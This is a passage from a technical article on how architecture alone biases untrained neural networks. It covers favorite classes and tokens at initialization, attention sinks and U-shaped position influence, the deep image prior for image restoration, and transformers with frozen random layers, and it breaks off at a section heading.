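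With two classes, an untrained network assigns a share Φ(√γ · Z) of the inputs to one of them, where Z is drawn from a standard normal distribution and Φ(z) is the probability that another such draw is below z. At γ = 0.47, about 6% of random networks put more than nine-tenths of the inputs into one class. Each additional ReLU layer raises γ. With ten layers, γ is about 6.8 and about 62% of random networks are that lopsided. The inputs are pure noise with no real classes, so the data can't explain the imbalance.

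Depth can only amplify a bias that another part of the design creates. Max pooling can create one because the largest of several values tends to be positive. Pixel values between 0 and 1 can also create one because they are not centered on zero, so even an antisymmetric activation such as tanh has nonzero averages. Lowering the ReLU curve by the right amount removes the bias. Francazi and colleagues also found the bias in ResNets and vision transformers, and it was stronger with real photographs than with noise.

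On a dataset with two equally large classes, a network that puts 95% of the inputs into one class can label at most 55% of them correctly, so training has to remove this bias first. Francazi and colleagues varied γ in a single architecture by changing only how they centered the inputs, and training took longer to remove the bias when γ was larger. They add that a bias toward one class could be useful when that class is more common.

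The order of operations within a layer can also matter. In *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2025) studied layer normalization and batch normalization, which shifts and rescales each unit's values to have a mean of zero across a batch of inputs. Normalizing after the ReLU kept the initial split close to even, while normalizing before it often left a strong bias because the ReLU then made the averages positive again.

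In another experiment, the researchers drew many sets of starting weights for one small ReLU network and sorted them by how evenly the untrained network split a balanced synthetic dataset between two classes. Networks with an even initial split learned both classes at similar rates. In the others, accuracy on the two classes differed well into early training. The architecture and data were the same, so the gap came from the starting weights. An engineer who compares designs by short training runs could therefore choose one that is doing well on only some of the classes.

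### A favorite token

A language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so a bias toward one output is easier to detect than in a classifier with two classes. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave untrained transformers 10,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded which next token scored highest for each sequence. The vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens, so if all were equally likely to score highest, each would do so about 0.002% of the time. The table shows how often the most common top-scoring token scored highest for each of the two random seeds they tried.

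| Untrained model | 64-token inputs | 256-token inputs | 1,024-token inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, small | 2.60%, 3.00% | 4.85%, 5.25% | 5.20%, 6.75% |
| GPT-2 style, 1.2 billion weights | 3.95%, 5.20% | 6.20%, 7.45% | 6.35%, 10.20% |
| LLaMA style, small | 0.06%, 0.09% | 0.06%, 0.06% | 0.07%, 0.07% |

The preference in the GPT-2-style models is very strong and grows with model size and input length. In the larger model, the first seed favored token 23,062 at every input length, and the second favored token 20,694. Li and colleagues used the same token vectors and output layer for both seeds, so the difference must come from the random weights in between. But one of the small GPT-2-style models favored a different token at each input length.

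The LLaMA-style model, which follows the design of Meta's LLaMA 2, showed a much weaker preference. Its most frequent token won between 6 and 9 times in 10,000, which is more than chance would produce, but that token changed with the input length for both seeds. At the same size, the favorite in the GPT-2-style models won 33 to 96 times as often as the one in the LLaMA-style model, so Li and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that the extreme preference is consistent across architectures.

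### Why different inputs produce similar vectors

A transformer scores each possible next token by comparing that token's vector with the final vector at the last position. If the final vectors for different inputs point in similar directions, the same few tokens tend to score highest. Li and colleagues compared these directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

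Unrelated random sequences should give a similarity near 0. In an untrained GPT-2-style model, the average similarity was 0.46. Removing the attention layers lowered it to 0.25, and removing the MLPs lowered it to almost exactly 0. Li and colleagues then found the token closest to the average direction in each of 100 random models. In 76% of the models, this was also the token the model favored most.

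The MLPs produce this contraction for the same reason that a ReLU classifier has a favorite class. Their activation function is asymmetric, so its outputs have a nonzero average that all inputs share. If two vectors have similarity ρ before a wide random ReLU layer, their similarity afterwards is

ρ′ = [√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ) ρ] / π

The similarity ρ between two unrelated inputs starts at 0. One ReLU layer raises it to 1/π, or 0.32, two layers raise it to 0.49, and further layers bring it ever closer to 1. With tanh, the similarity stays at 0. The classifier's γ equals ρ/(1 − ρ), which gives the figure of 6.8 for ten ReLU layers.

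GPT-2 uses GELU instead of ReLU, and GELU is nearly symmetric for inputs very close to zero. Layer normalization raises the inputs' standard deviation from about 0.011 to about 0.55, which is enough for GELU's asymmetry to matter. Residual connections slow the contraction because they carry each input's own vector past the MLP.

The activation probably also explains the weak result for the LLaMA-style model. LLaMA's MLPs multiply the activation's output by a second random weighted sum of the same input. For two unrelated inputs, these sums are equally likely to have the same sign or opposite signs, so the common part cancels on average.

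Attention cannot start the contraction but strongly amplifies it. With small random weights, all the attention scores are close to zero, so the softmax gives every visible token nearly the same share, and the layer simply averages their vectors. Suppose these vectors have already passed through one ReLU layer. A fraction 1/π of their squared length then comes from the part that all tokens share, and the rest is particular to each token. Averaging T vectors keeps the shared part and divides the squared length of the rest by T. The similarity between two unrelated sequences is then

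(1/π) / [1/π + (1 − 1/π)/T] = T / (T + π − 1)

For 128 tokens this is 0.98, compared with 0.49 if a second ReLU layer replaces attention. The formula also shows why longer inputs strengthen the preference.

### A trace of the seed after training

Li and colleagues next tested whether traces of the starting bias remain after training. They trained a small model on web text, gave the trained and untrained versions the same random inputs, and compared the entries of the last hidden vector that had been largest on average before training. The correlation between the two versions was small, but it was generally higher than the correlation between the untrained version and a model that had started from another seed.

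They turned this into a test called SeedPrint, which checks whether two models have a common origin:

1. Feed both models the same random inputs and average each model's outputs.
2. Find the output entries that are among the largest on average in both models.
3. For each of these entries, measure how similarly the two models rank the inputs.
4. Compare these correlations with the ones that the same procedure gives for two tables of random numbers.

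The SeedPrint test does not require a favorite token. Li and colleagues ran it mainly on LLaMA-style models. They trained small models from four seeds on about ten billion tokens each, and SeedPrint matched every trained model to its own starting weights, with p-values between 0.003 and 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The four mismatched pairs all had p-values above 0.03, although the models had seen the same text in the same order. This is good evidence that some trace of the starting weights survives training of this length, but four matched and four mismatched pairs are too few to estimate the test's error rate.

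SeedPrint also linked a larger model, LLaMA-2-7B, to Code Llama, a descendant that Meta had trained on another 500 billion tokens. Li and colleagues were comparing two trained models here, so the similarity may come from LLaMA-2's original training rather than from its seed. A correlation this weak can show where a model came from, but it probably has little effect on what the model writes.

### Attention sinks

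Trained language models often give a large share of their attention to the first token, even when it has no meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The usual explanation is that a model learns this because the attention shares must add up to 1, so a layer must put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant.

Li and colleagues propose that the first token stands out before training. In an untrained transformer, the attention output at position i is roughly the average of i unrelated vectors, so its variance is 1/i of a single vector's variance. The first position has only one vector, so its output keeps the full variance. In a random attention layer, the measured variance followed this rule almost exactly.

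To test the connection, they trained small LLaMA-style models in which they multiplied the attention output at position i by either √i or √(i/T), where T is the maximum length. Both factors make the initial variance equal at every position. They then counted how many attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) gave the first token more than a quarter of their attention on average. The unmodified model had many such heads, the model with √i had clearly fewer, and the model with √(i/T) had almost none. All three models predicted text about equally well.

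The experiment shows that a small change to the architecture can nearly eliminate attention sinks. It is weaker evidence that the starting variance causes them, because the factors stayed in place throughout training. The two factors also equalize the starting variance to the same degree but had different effects, so the overall size of the attention outputs must matter too.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace the first token's role to the causal mask, which makes it the only token that every position can attend to. They proved that in a transformer made only of causally masked attention layers, the first token's share of the total influence on every position approaches 100% as layers are added. The theorem holds for both random and trained weights, as long as the query and key weights stay bounded, because softmax gives every visible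 token some attention. If the mask makes a group of opening tokens visible to every position, the influence concentrates on that group. Wu and colleagues note that other researchers had already observed attention sinks on all the opening tokens in models with such masks.

### Why early and late tokens have more influence

A small example shows how the causal mask produces this effect. Suppose a network has four tokens and two attention layers, and each position averages its own vector and those of all earlier positions. After one layer, the first position contains only token 1, the second is half token 1 and half token 2, the third contains a third of each of the first three tokens, and the fourth contains a quarter of each token. In the second layer, the last position averages these four mixtures. Token 1 therefore has a weight of ¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) ≈ 0.52 in the result, while token 4 has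 a weight of ¼ × ¼ ≈ 0.06.

Residual connections favor the last token, because its own vector can bypass the averaging. Let M be the matrix whose row i has 1/i in its first i places and zeros elsewhere, and let I be the identity matrix. If attention contributes a share α of each layer's output, one layer applies (1 − α)I + αM, and H layers apply the Hth power of this matrix. The last row of that power gives each token's influence on the last position. For two layers and α = ½, the power is (I + 2M + M²)/4, and the influence of token 4, the last token, is (1 + 2 × ¼ + 1/16)/4 = 0.39.

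| Layers | Attention share α | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (no residual connections) | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 | ½ | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 24 | ½ | 0.997 | 0.003 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 24 | 1/10 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

With two layers and equal mixing, influence follows a U-shape, with the first and last tokens mattering more than those between them. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives general formulas for this model and argues that the U-shape is an inherent property of causal transformers with residual connections. The third row qualifies this claim. If attention keeps the same share in every layer, a deep enough network loses the U-shape, and almost all the influence goes to the first token. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026)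 proves this for any constant share above zero. At realistic depths, a U-shape therefore requires attention to contribute only a small part of each layer's output.

Chowdhury tested the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer language model from Alibaba. The test measured how strongly a small change in each token's starting vector affected the sum of the output scores at the last position. With random weights and 2,048 tokens, the effect formed a smooth U-shape across positions, with a rank correlation of 0.99 with the theory's predictions. Untrained GPT-2 models gave a similar shape.

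Removing the position encoding made almost no difference. Qwen2's encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. If a random vector is equally likely to point in any direction, rotating it doesn't change that, so the encoding can't favor any position until training has given the queries and keys some structure.

The middle of the input is a "dead zone", as Chowdhury calls it, only in networks without residual connections. In these networks, for long inputs, the influence density at relative position x is (ln 1/x)^(H−1)/(H − 1)!, where H is the number of layers. With 24 layers, this is about 10⁻²⁶ halfway through the input, compared with 1 at every position in a one-layer network. In the untrained Qwen2, which has residual connections, the most influential positions had only about 100 times as much influence as the least influential.

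In the pretrained version of Qwen2-0.5B, the U-shape remained and the ratio had grown to about 1,000. Training had also added sharp peaks, which appeared at the boundaries between excerpts when Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents. But the U-shape after training may not be left over from the untrained network. Recent words are usually the most useful for predicting the next one, so training would probably favor the end of the input in any architecture.

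Herasimchyk and colleagues studied ten pretrained models with between 3 and 176 billion weights. They measured how much attention contributed to each layer's output and used these shares to predict the influence of every position. They defined the error as how far the predicted influence would have to move to match the measured influence, as a fraction of the input's length. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average error was 0.09, compared with 0.60 when they assumed equal mixing and 0.62 when they ignored residual connections.

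Some of these models use ALiBi, a position encoding that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. For those models, the prediction worked even after Herasimchyk and colleagues removed all information about the text's content from the attention scores. The mask, the position encoding and the residual connections thus explain most of each position's average influence. But the architecture alone doesn't determine the result, because the attention shares came from trained weights.

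### From influence to retrieval

Interest in the U-shape comes largely from a retrieval problem. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Claude answered questions about a set of documents best when the relevant document came first or last, and described the models as "lost in the middle". The U-shape in untrained networks might help explain this, but Chowdhury notes that gradient influence does not directly measure retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to future work. A token can strongly affect the output scores without helping the model find the right answer, and a trained model can attend to a relevant passage wherever it is.

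Wu and colleagues measured retrieval directly in small attention-only networks. Each input had eight labeled items followed by a query item, and the network had to find the query's label among the eight. When the correct item was equally likely to be at any position during training, the networks retrieved early items better than later ones, and the difference grew with the number of layers. This result agrees with their theorem about the causal mask but does not show a U-shaped pattern.

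In these experiments, the architecture by itself favored early items. Retrieval followed a U-shape, worse in the middle than at either end, only when the networks had a position encoding and the correct item was always first or last during training. With a causal mask and no position encoding, the networks learned to favor the first position but not the last. The networks with the U-shape had only two layers, so the balance between architecture and data could differ in large language models.

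## Restoring images with an untrained convolutional network

In a trained language model, the architecture's effects are hard to separate from those of the training text. They are easier to isolate in image restoration, because a convolutional network can repair a damaged photograph without using any other image. *Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) introduced this method, which still goes by that name. Researchers at the time usually thought restoration networks succeeded because they had learned from large datasets what photographs look like.

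### How the method works

To remove noise from an image x₀, the method follows four steps:

1. Fill an array z, as high and wide as the image, with random numbers and keep it fixed.
2. Feed z into a convolutional network f with random weights θ. The output f_θ(z) is an image.
3. Change the weights by gradient descent to make the output more like the damaged image, which means reducing ‖f_θ(z) − x₀‖².
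4. Stop after a limited number of steps and keep the output at that point.

The standard network has about two million weights and an hourglass shape. Its first half shrinks the input, and its second half enlarges the result through upsampling layers.

Other kinds of damage require only a different comparison in step 3. To enlarge a small image, the method shrinks the output to the small image's size before comparing the two. To fill in missing pixels, it compares only the pixels that are present.

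This objective does not specify what a good photograph looks like. In denoising, the noisy image itself minimizes the objective, so any improvement has to come from the images the network produces before it reaches that minimum.

Ulyanov and colleagues tested this by fitting the same kind of network to four targets: a photograph, the photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The error fell quickly for the first two and much more slowly for the others. The shuffled image has the same pixel values as the photograph, so the arrangement of the pixels must explain the difference in speed.

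The standard measure of restoration quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. An increase of 10 decibels means the mean squared error is ten times smaller, and an increase of 3 decibels means it is about half as large. The table gives the average PSNR in the original tests.

| Task | Deep image prior | Methods without training | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising nine color images | 29.22 | Non-local means 30.26, CBM3D 31.42 | – |
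| Enlarging four times, Set5 images | 29.90 | Bicubic interpolation 28.43 | SRResNet 32.10 |
| Enlarging four times, Set14 images | 27.00 | Bicubic interpolation 26.05 | SRResNet 28.53 |

The noisy images in the first row start at about 20.2 decibels, so the method removed about seven-eighths of the squared error. Averaging the outputs of the last steps raised the score to 30.43, and also averaging two runs raised it to 31.00. This was still slightly below the score of CBM3D, a hand-designed algorithm from 2007 that finds similar patches in an image and filters them together.

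When enlarging images, the method closed about 40% of the gap in decibels between bicubic interpolation, which uses a simple formula, and SRResNet, a network trained on other images. Ulyanov and colleagues judged that it closed most of the gap visually. These results support a strong role for the architecture, but they also show that training added a good deal.

### Why the network fits coarse structure first

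Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies make up broad shapes and gradual shading, and high frequencies make up fine detail. Photographs have most of their strength in the low frequencies, while random noise is equally strong at all frequencies. A network that fits low frequencies first, a tendency researchers call spectral bias, will therefore reproduce most of the photograph before most of the noise.

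*The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* (Chakrabarty and Maji, 2019) demonstrates this bias with a one-dimensional signal, the sum of a wave with 5 cycles and a wave with 50. A convolutional network fitted the 5-cycle wave after 45 steps and the 50-cycle wave after 151. A network with fully connected layers instead of convolutions fitted both waves at the same rate, whatever its width or depth.

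A linear model shows how such a difference in speed can arise. Suppose the output is **Jc**, where **c** is a list of weights that start at zero and **J** is a fixed matrix. One can split the target into components along the singular vectors of **J**, which are directions that gradient descent fits independently of one another. If direction i has singular value σᵢ and the step size is η, the fraction of that component still missing after τ steps is

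(1 − ησᵢ²)^τ

If ησ² is 0.1 for a low-frequency component and 0.001 for a high-frequency one, the model fits 99.5% of the first and only 5% of the second after 50 steps. After 5,000 steps, it has fitted more than 99% of both. Stopping at step 50 therefore keeps the coarse structure and leaves out most of the fine detail, including the noise.

For a real network, each entry of **J** measures how much one output pixel changes when one weight changes slightly. **J** normally changes during training, but in a very wide network it stays nearly constant, so the linear formula still applies approximately.

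Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2020) used this fact in *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* to prove that early stopping removes noise. Their network has two layers, ReLU activations and a fixed smoothing filter. They showed that its singular vectors are approximately sine and cosine waves, and that its singular values depend only on the filter. With common smoothing filters, the singular values fall steeply as the frequency of the waves rises.

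Suppose the clean signal **x** consists of the p lowest-frequency waves out of n, and the observed signal **y** also contains random noise of total size ς. With high probability, the error at a suitable stopping time is at most

(1 − ησₚ²)^τ ‖**x**‖ + ς√(2p/n) + ε‖**y**‖

The first term is the part of the signal the network has not yet fitted, and the second is the noise it has already fitted. If the signal uses 1% of the waves, the second term is at most 2% of the noise's squared size. The third term is the error from treating the network as linear, which shrinks as the network gets wider.

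The proof requires an unrealistically wide network. The number of channels (the parallel images that a layer computes) must grow as n/ε⁸, so an ε of 0.1 requires a hundred million channels per pixel, times a constant. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, but Arridge, Denker and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Image Prior for Computed Tomography Reconstruction* that most implementations use Adam.

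The theorem is therefore better as an explanation of the mechanism than as a guarantee for practical networks, though the mechanism does seem to carry over to them. In a four-layer network with 64 channels, Heckel and Soltanolkotabi found that the leading directions still resembled low-frequency waves and changed little over 3,500 steps.

### The role of upsampling

Convolution alone does not explain the bias. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi compared generators with fixed smoothing filters to ones with trainable filters. With fixed filters, fitting a simple medical test image took less than a tenth as many steps as fitting noise. With trainable filters, the difference was smaller and almost vanished when the network had 16 times as many weights as the image had pixels.

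Chakrabarty and Maji found a bias in networks with trainable filters, but it depended on the networks' depth and width. Deeper networks separated the two waves more, while those with 1,280 channels per layer usually fitted the fast wave first. A fixed smoothing filter is therefore a more dependable source of the bias.

Most image generators contain a smoothing filter, even if their designers did not deliberately add one. Bilinear upsampling, for example, fills each new pixel with an average of its neighbors, which is a convolution with a fixed smoothing filter. It dampens high frequencies more than nearest-neighbor upsampling, which copies pixels. The more a layer enlarges its input, the smoother the result at a given step.

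The smoothness is already present in the random network. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior*, Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues (2019) proved that the output approaches a Gaussian process as the number of channels grows. In this process, the covariance between two pixels of the same output depends only on their relative position.

Without upsampling, each convolutional ReLU layer changes the correlation between two pixels by the same formula by which a wide, fully connected ReLU layer with random weights changes the similarity between two inputs. Different pixels in the noise z start uncorrelated, so every pair in the output has the same correlation, however far apart the pixels are. Such an image is a uniform shade with noise on top. Upsampling makes nearby pixels more correlated than distant ones, so the random output looks smooth.

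A network without convolutions can also have a useful spectral bias. Chakrabarty and Maji trained a fully connected ReLU network to take the coordinates of a pixel and return its color. At its best training step, it scored 27.58 decibels in denoising, compared with 27.47 for the deep image prior. A fully connected network that produced the whole image from noise reached only 20.54. Neighboring pixels have similar coordinates, so a network that computes a smooth function of the coordinates produces a smooth image.

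### What "untrained" means here

The method adjusts the network's weights, usually over thousands of steps, using no image other than the damaged one. Before the first step, the output is unrelated to the damaged image.

The network can also represent the damage. When Ulyanov and colleagues restored a heavily compressed photograph, the blocky compression artifacts were gone after 2,400 training steps and back after 50,000. The architecture therefore makes the network learn coarse structure sooner, but sets no hard limit on what it can learn. Without early stopping, the same architecture and objective eventually reproduce the damaged image, so the stopping rule is part of the prior.

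Stopping early also keeps the weights near their starting values. In Heckel and Soltanolkotabi's measurements, the weights had to move much farther from those values to fit noise than to fit an image.

The bias can also be used without relying on the order of fitting. Cheng and colleagues filled in missing pixels of a small image without gradient descent, by calculating the most likely values under the Gaussian process. As they increased the number of channels from 16 to 512, the deep image prior's score approached that of the Gaussian process, so in this case gradient descent and the function prior favored similar images. The researchers left open whether this also holds for deeper networks.

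A small enough network imposes a hard limit on the images it can produce. The deep decoder, which Heckel and Hand introduced in 2019, has fixed upsampling, ReLU activations, normalization and trainable mixing of channels at each pixel, but no trainable spatial filters. *Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems* (Alkhouri, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives its standard size as 100,224 weights, while a color image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers.

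Heckel and Hand proved that, with high probability, a one-layer deep decoder can fit at most a fraction 20k² log(n₀)/n of the squared size of random noise, however long it is trained. Here k is the number of channels, n₀ the number of input pixels and n the number of output pixels. The limit is about 22% for a network with 16 channels that enlarges its input from 256 by 256 to 512 by 512 pixels. It also makes fine textures harder to reproduce.

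Heckel and Soltanolkotabi tested a small and a larger deep decoder on 100 noisy photographs with a starting score of 20.60 decibels. The small one reached 27.84 decibels without early stopping, and the larger one reached 28.08 with it. The original deep image prior scored 25.76, and the BM3D denoising algorithm scored 25.52. The researchers added identical noise to all three color channels, so this ranking may not hold for ordinary color noise.

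The claim that the method uses "no other images" needs a small qualification, because people choose the architecture, step size and number of steps after seeing which settings work on test images. Ulyanov and colleagues found, for example, that adding skip connections, which pass information directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half, made the network much worse at filling large holes. *Automating Parameter Selection in Deep Image Prior for Fluorescence Microscopy Image Denoising* (2026) uses other images explicitly, transferring the architecture settings and stopping point between similar microscope images.

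### Deciding when to stop

In practice there is no clean image to compare with, so it is hard to know when the output is at its best. Alkhouri and colleagues denoised four photographs of cats with the same starting weights and the same z, and the best stopping point differed for each one.

One common rule is to stop fitting when the output changes least from step to step, on the assumption that the network has by then reproduced the image but not yet the noise. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior* that this rule often stops too early on images with a lot of fine detail.

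Their alternative starts from an ideal case with two photographs of the same scene, each with its own independent noise. If the network fits only the first, the average squared difference between its output and the second equals the output's true error plus the variance of the noise. Because that variance is constant, the difference and the true error are smallest at the same step.

When they have only one photograph, they use a substitute for the second. One rule hides 2% of the pixels during fitting and checks the output against them. Another compares one color channel of the output with a different channel of the noisy image. On a set of city photographs with Gaussian noise, the color rule stopped on average 0.18 decibels below the best possible result, compared with 2.75 for the older rule. The hidden-pixel rule was less reliable. On one set of medical images whose noise depended on brightness,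 it stopped 4.49 decibels below the best possible result, compared with 2.93 for the older rule.

Cheng and colleagues avoided the stopping problem by adding random noise to every weight update and averaging the outputs over many steps. The weights then keep moving among settings that fit the image roughly, and the network never fits the noise completely. The method scored 30.81 decibels on the nine color images, compared with 28.08 for ordinary early stopping and 31.68 for CBM3D.

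### Medical images and trained methods

The method is still in use in 2026, mainly where clean training images are scarce, as in medical scanning and microscopy. *A Zero-Shot Deep Image Prior Framework for Denoising and Deconvolution* (2026), for example, uses it to remove noise and blur from microscope images.

In computed tomography (CT), a scanner measures X-rays that pass through an object from many angles, and a computer reconstructs the interior. The deep image prior treats the scan as another kind of image damage. It simulates a scan of the network's output and compares the result with the real measurements. Arridge and colleagues tested it on a real scan of a walnut, with only 7,680 measurements for an image of about 251,000 pixels.

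| Method | Best PSNR | With automatic stopping | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep image prior | 28.58 | 26.10 | 17.55 |
| With a total variation penalty | 28.40 | 27.52 | 26.32 |
| Self-guided version | 28.83 | 26.11 | 28.82 |
| With a pretrained denoiser | 30.98 | 30.97 | 30.97 |

Total variation is a classical penalty on differences between neighboring pixels. Used without a network, it scored about 26.9 when the researchers tuned it against the correct answer. The plain deep image prior could beat this score only with a good stopping point, and it did worse with the automatic rule.

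The self-guided version adjusts its input as well as its weights and adds a penalty that keeps the two consistent, which almost eliminated the late decline. Adding a denoiser trained on other images raised the best score by 2.4 decibels. This gain roughly measures what the architecture could not supply, although it comes from one slice of one walnut and one random seed.

The survey by Alkhouri and colleagues is more favorable to methods that use no training data. It cites experiments in which the self-guided version outperformed a supervised network at reconstructing magnetic resonance images, and others in which a related variant matched or beat diffusion models trained on large datasets. Several of the survey's authors developed these variants, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. The variants also add penalties and update the input, so their success is not due to the architecture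 alone. Their main practical drawback is that they are slow, because every image requires a new optimization.

### Smoothness without objects

Because the bias favors smoothness, restoration fails when the damage is smoother than the image. Chakrabarty and Maji added low-frequency noise to two photographs with a lot of fine texture. After 20 steps, the network had fitted the noise but not the texture, and after 500 it had fitted both, never producing a clean photograph.

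A checkerboard is hard to fit for the same reason. Like the parity function, it is hard despite its very short rule, which is that the color of a square depends only on whether its row and column numbers add up to an even number. Neighboring pixels always differ, and Heckel and Soltanolkotabi found that their network fitted the pattern as slowly as noise.

The prior also includes some self-similarity. The network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so patches in different places tend to resemble one another. When part of a wall or a lawn is missing, the network can continue the surrounding texture into the gap. Ulyanov and colleagues did not expect it to fill in a missing part of a face, because neither the architecture nor the rest of the photograph provides the necessary knowledge of what faces look like.

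## What frozen random layers can do when other parts are trained

The deep image prior trains every weight but uses only one image. Researchers can instead use plenty of training data but leave most layers frozen at their random starting weights. Training cannot store anything about the task in the frozen layers, so if the network still performs well, either the random layers already provide much of the computation or the few trained parts contribute more than their size suggests.

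### Random features

In the simplest version, training changes only the final layer. The network computes

f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x)

Each random feature φᵢ is the output of a unit whose random weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only the output weights w₁ to w_m, which is easy because fitting a weighted sum is linear regression. But the network can compute only weighted sums of these random features.

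Even two random features can do more than a single threshold unit, which cannot compute XOR. Suppose two ReLU units without offsets have drawn the weights (0.6, 0.4) and (−0.5, −0.7).

| Inputs | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | 0.7 minus both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 1.0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| (+1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| (−1, +1) | 0 | 0 | +0.7 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 1.2 | −0.5 |

A final layer with weights of −1 and an offset of 0.7 therefore gives the signs of XOR. If all four random weights had been positive, no final layer could have done this. With two features, success depends on the random seed, but with hundreds of features there is almost always a combination that works.

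Early evidence that random features can be useful came from image recognition. In *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009) tested small convolutional networks on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of objects. Networks with two layers of random filters and a trained classifier on top reached almost 63% accuracy, where guessing would give about 1%. Learning the filters raised this only to just over 65%. Jarrett and colleagues found that the operations after the filters mattered a great deal, most of all the combination of rectification, which removes minus signs, and a step that evens out local contrast.

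*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) cites a 2011 study by Saxe and colleagues as showing that training improved convolutional networks little compared with changing their architecture. This is because convolution and pooling produce useful features with almost any filter. If the input is a wave of frequency k, convolving it with a filter ψ gives a wave of the same frequency, with its strength multiplied by |ψ̂(k)|, the filter's strength at that frequency. Summing the squared output over all positions gives a total proportional to |ψ̂(k)|², wherever the crests of the wave lie. A random filter is stronger at some frequencies than at others, so the pooled unit responds to a particular kind of texture regardless of its exact position.

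Engineers can therefore use random weights to rank candidate architectures quickly, since they have to train only the final classifier for each one. The small gap on Caltech-101 partly reflects how little the training methods of 2009 could add, so the gap is unlikely to be as small today.

### Transformers with trained embeddings

Zhong and Andreas used frozen layers to study why transformers are good at tasks such as arithmetic. The architecture might make these abilities easy to learn, or transformers might already have them in some form before training. The researchers trained only the input embeddings (the vectors for tokens and positions) and the output layer that scores the next token in a two-layer, GPT-2-style transformer. They froze all the attention layers and MLPs. In the largest networks, which used vectors of 1,024 numbers, the trained parts made up between 0.4% and 2.4% of the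 weights, depending on the task.

The four main tasks were adding modulo 199 (where the sum starts again from 0 after 198), retrieving the value paired with a given marker in a list, adding ten-digit numbers, and judging whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The table gives the median test accuracy over ten random seeds.

| Task | Frozen, width 1,024 | Frozen, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
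|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100.0% | 1.3% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| Retrieval | 100.0% | 7.5% | 100.0% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100.0% | 26.6% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100.0% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100.0% |

The wide frozen networks solved every task, but narrow ones mostly failed, even on modular addition, where a fully trained network of the same width did well. The parentheses task is a weak test, because a transformer whose attention only added up all the earlier tokens scored 97.3% on it.

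Zhong and Andreas attribute the success partly to an inductive bias specific to transformers. They compared transformers with an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time. Even with all its weights trained, the LSTM scored only 53.0% on ten-digit addition, but it scored at least 99.5% on the other three tasks, so the comparison clearly favors transformers on only one task.

This method gives the trained parts more influence than random-feature learning does, because changing the input vectors changes what the frozen layers compute. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output layer, which is random-feature learning in the strict sense, accuracy fell to 17.7% on retrieval and 27.3% on ten-digit addition. On modular addition, accuracy was 47.9% on the training examples but 0.4% on the test examples, no better than guessing. Training only the input vectors solved the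 other three tasks, but accuracy on modular addition was 68.3% on the training examples and 1.2% on the test examples.

In modular addition, the trained embeddings can contain much of the solution. They place the numbers around circles, as fully trained transformers also do. If the number n sits at an angle of 2πn/199, adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum modulo 199, because a full turn leads back to 0. The frozen layers still have to combine the two numbers, but this arrangement makes that much easier.

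The embeddings also concentrate the computation in a few directions. In the modular addition task, Zhong and Andreas found that ten directions accounted for 63.6% of the variation in the vectors after the first frozen layer, compared with 21.5% in a fully trained network. The ten most variable units in the network with frozen layers accounted for only 3.3%. This network therefore spreads its computation over many units, unlike a supermask, which keeps useful random weights and deletes the rest.

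A frozen network does worse when the task needs many independent directions. Zhong and Andreas trained transformers with frozen random layers to imitate other random transformers, and the error rose sharply as the target's width grew from 12 to 32.

### Memorization and language

Some tasks have no rule for the frozen layers to help with, so the network has to memorize every answer in its trained weights. Zhong and Andreas tested this by giving each of 262,144 pairs of numbers a random answer between 1 and 512, which takes log₂ 512 = 9 bits to store. A fully trained transformer of width 128 learned 80.5% of the answers, or 2.88 bits per trained weight. With frozen layers, the network learned 4.5%, or 0.41 bits per trained weight. The frozen network had fewer weights to train, and it also stored much less in each one.

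Language requires both memorized facts and general rules. On TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, Zhong and Andreas report a prediction error of 2.64 for a frozen transformer of width 512 and 1.35 for the best fully trained models. These errors correspond to perplexities of 14 and about 4, where perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to choose among. The frozen network, with about ten million trained weights, did roughly as well as a fully trained network of width 32 with 0.7 million weights. Its stories were mostly grammatical and stayed on topic but made little sense.

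Frozen transformers with two layers predicted the stories better than those with four, even though adding layers usually improves a language model when all of its layers are trained.

### Freezing only the queries and keys

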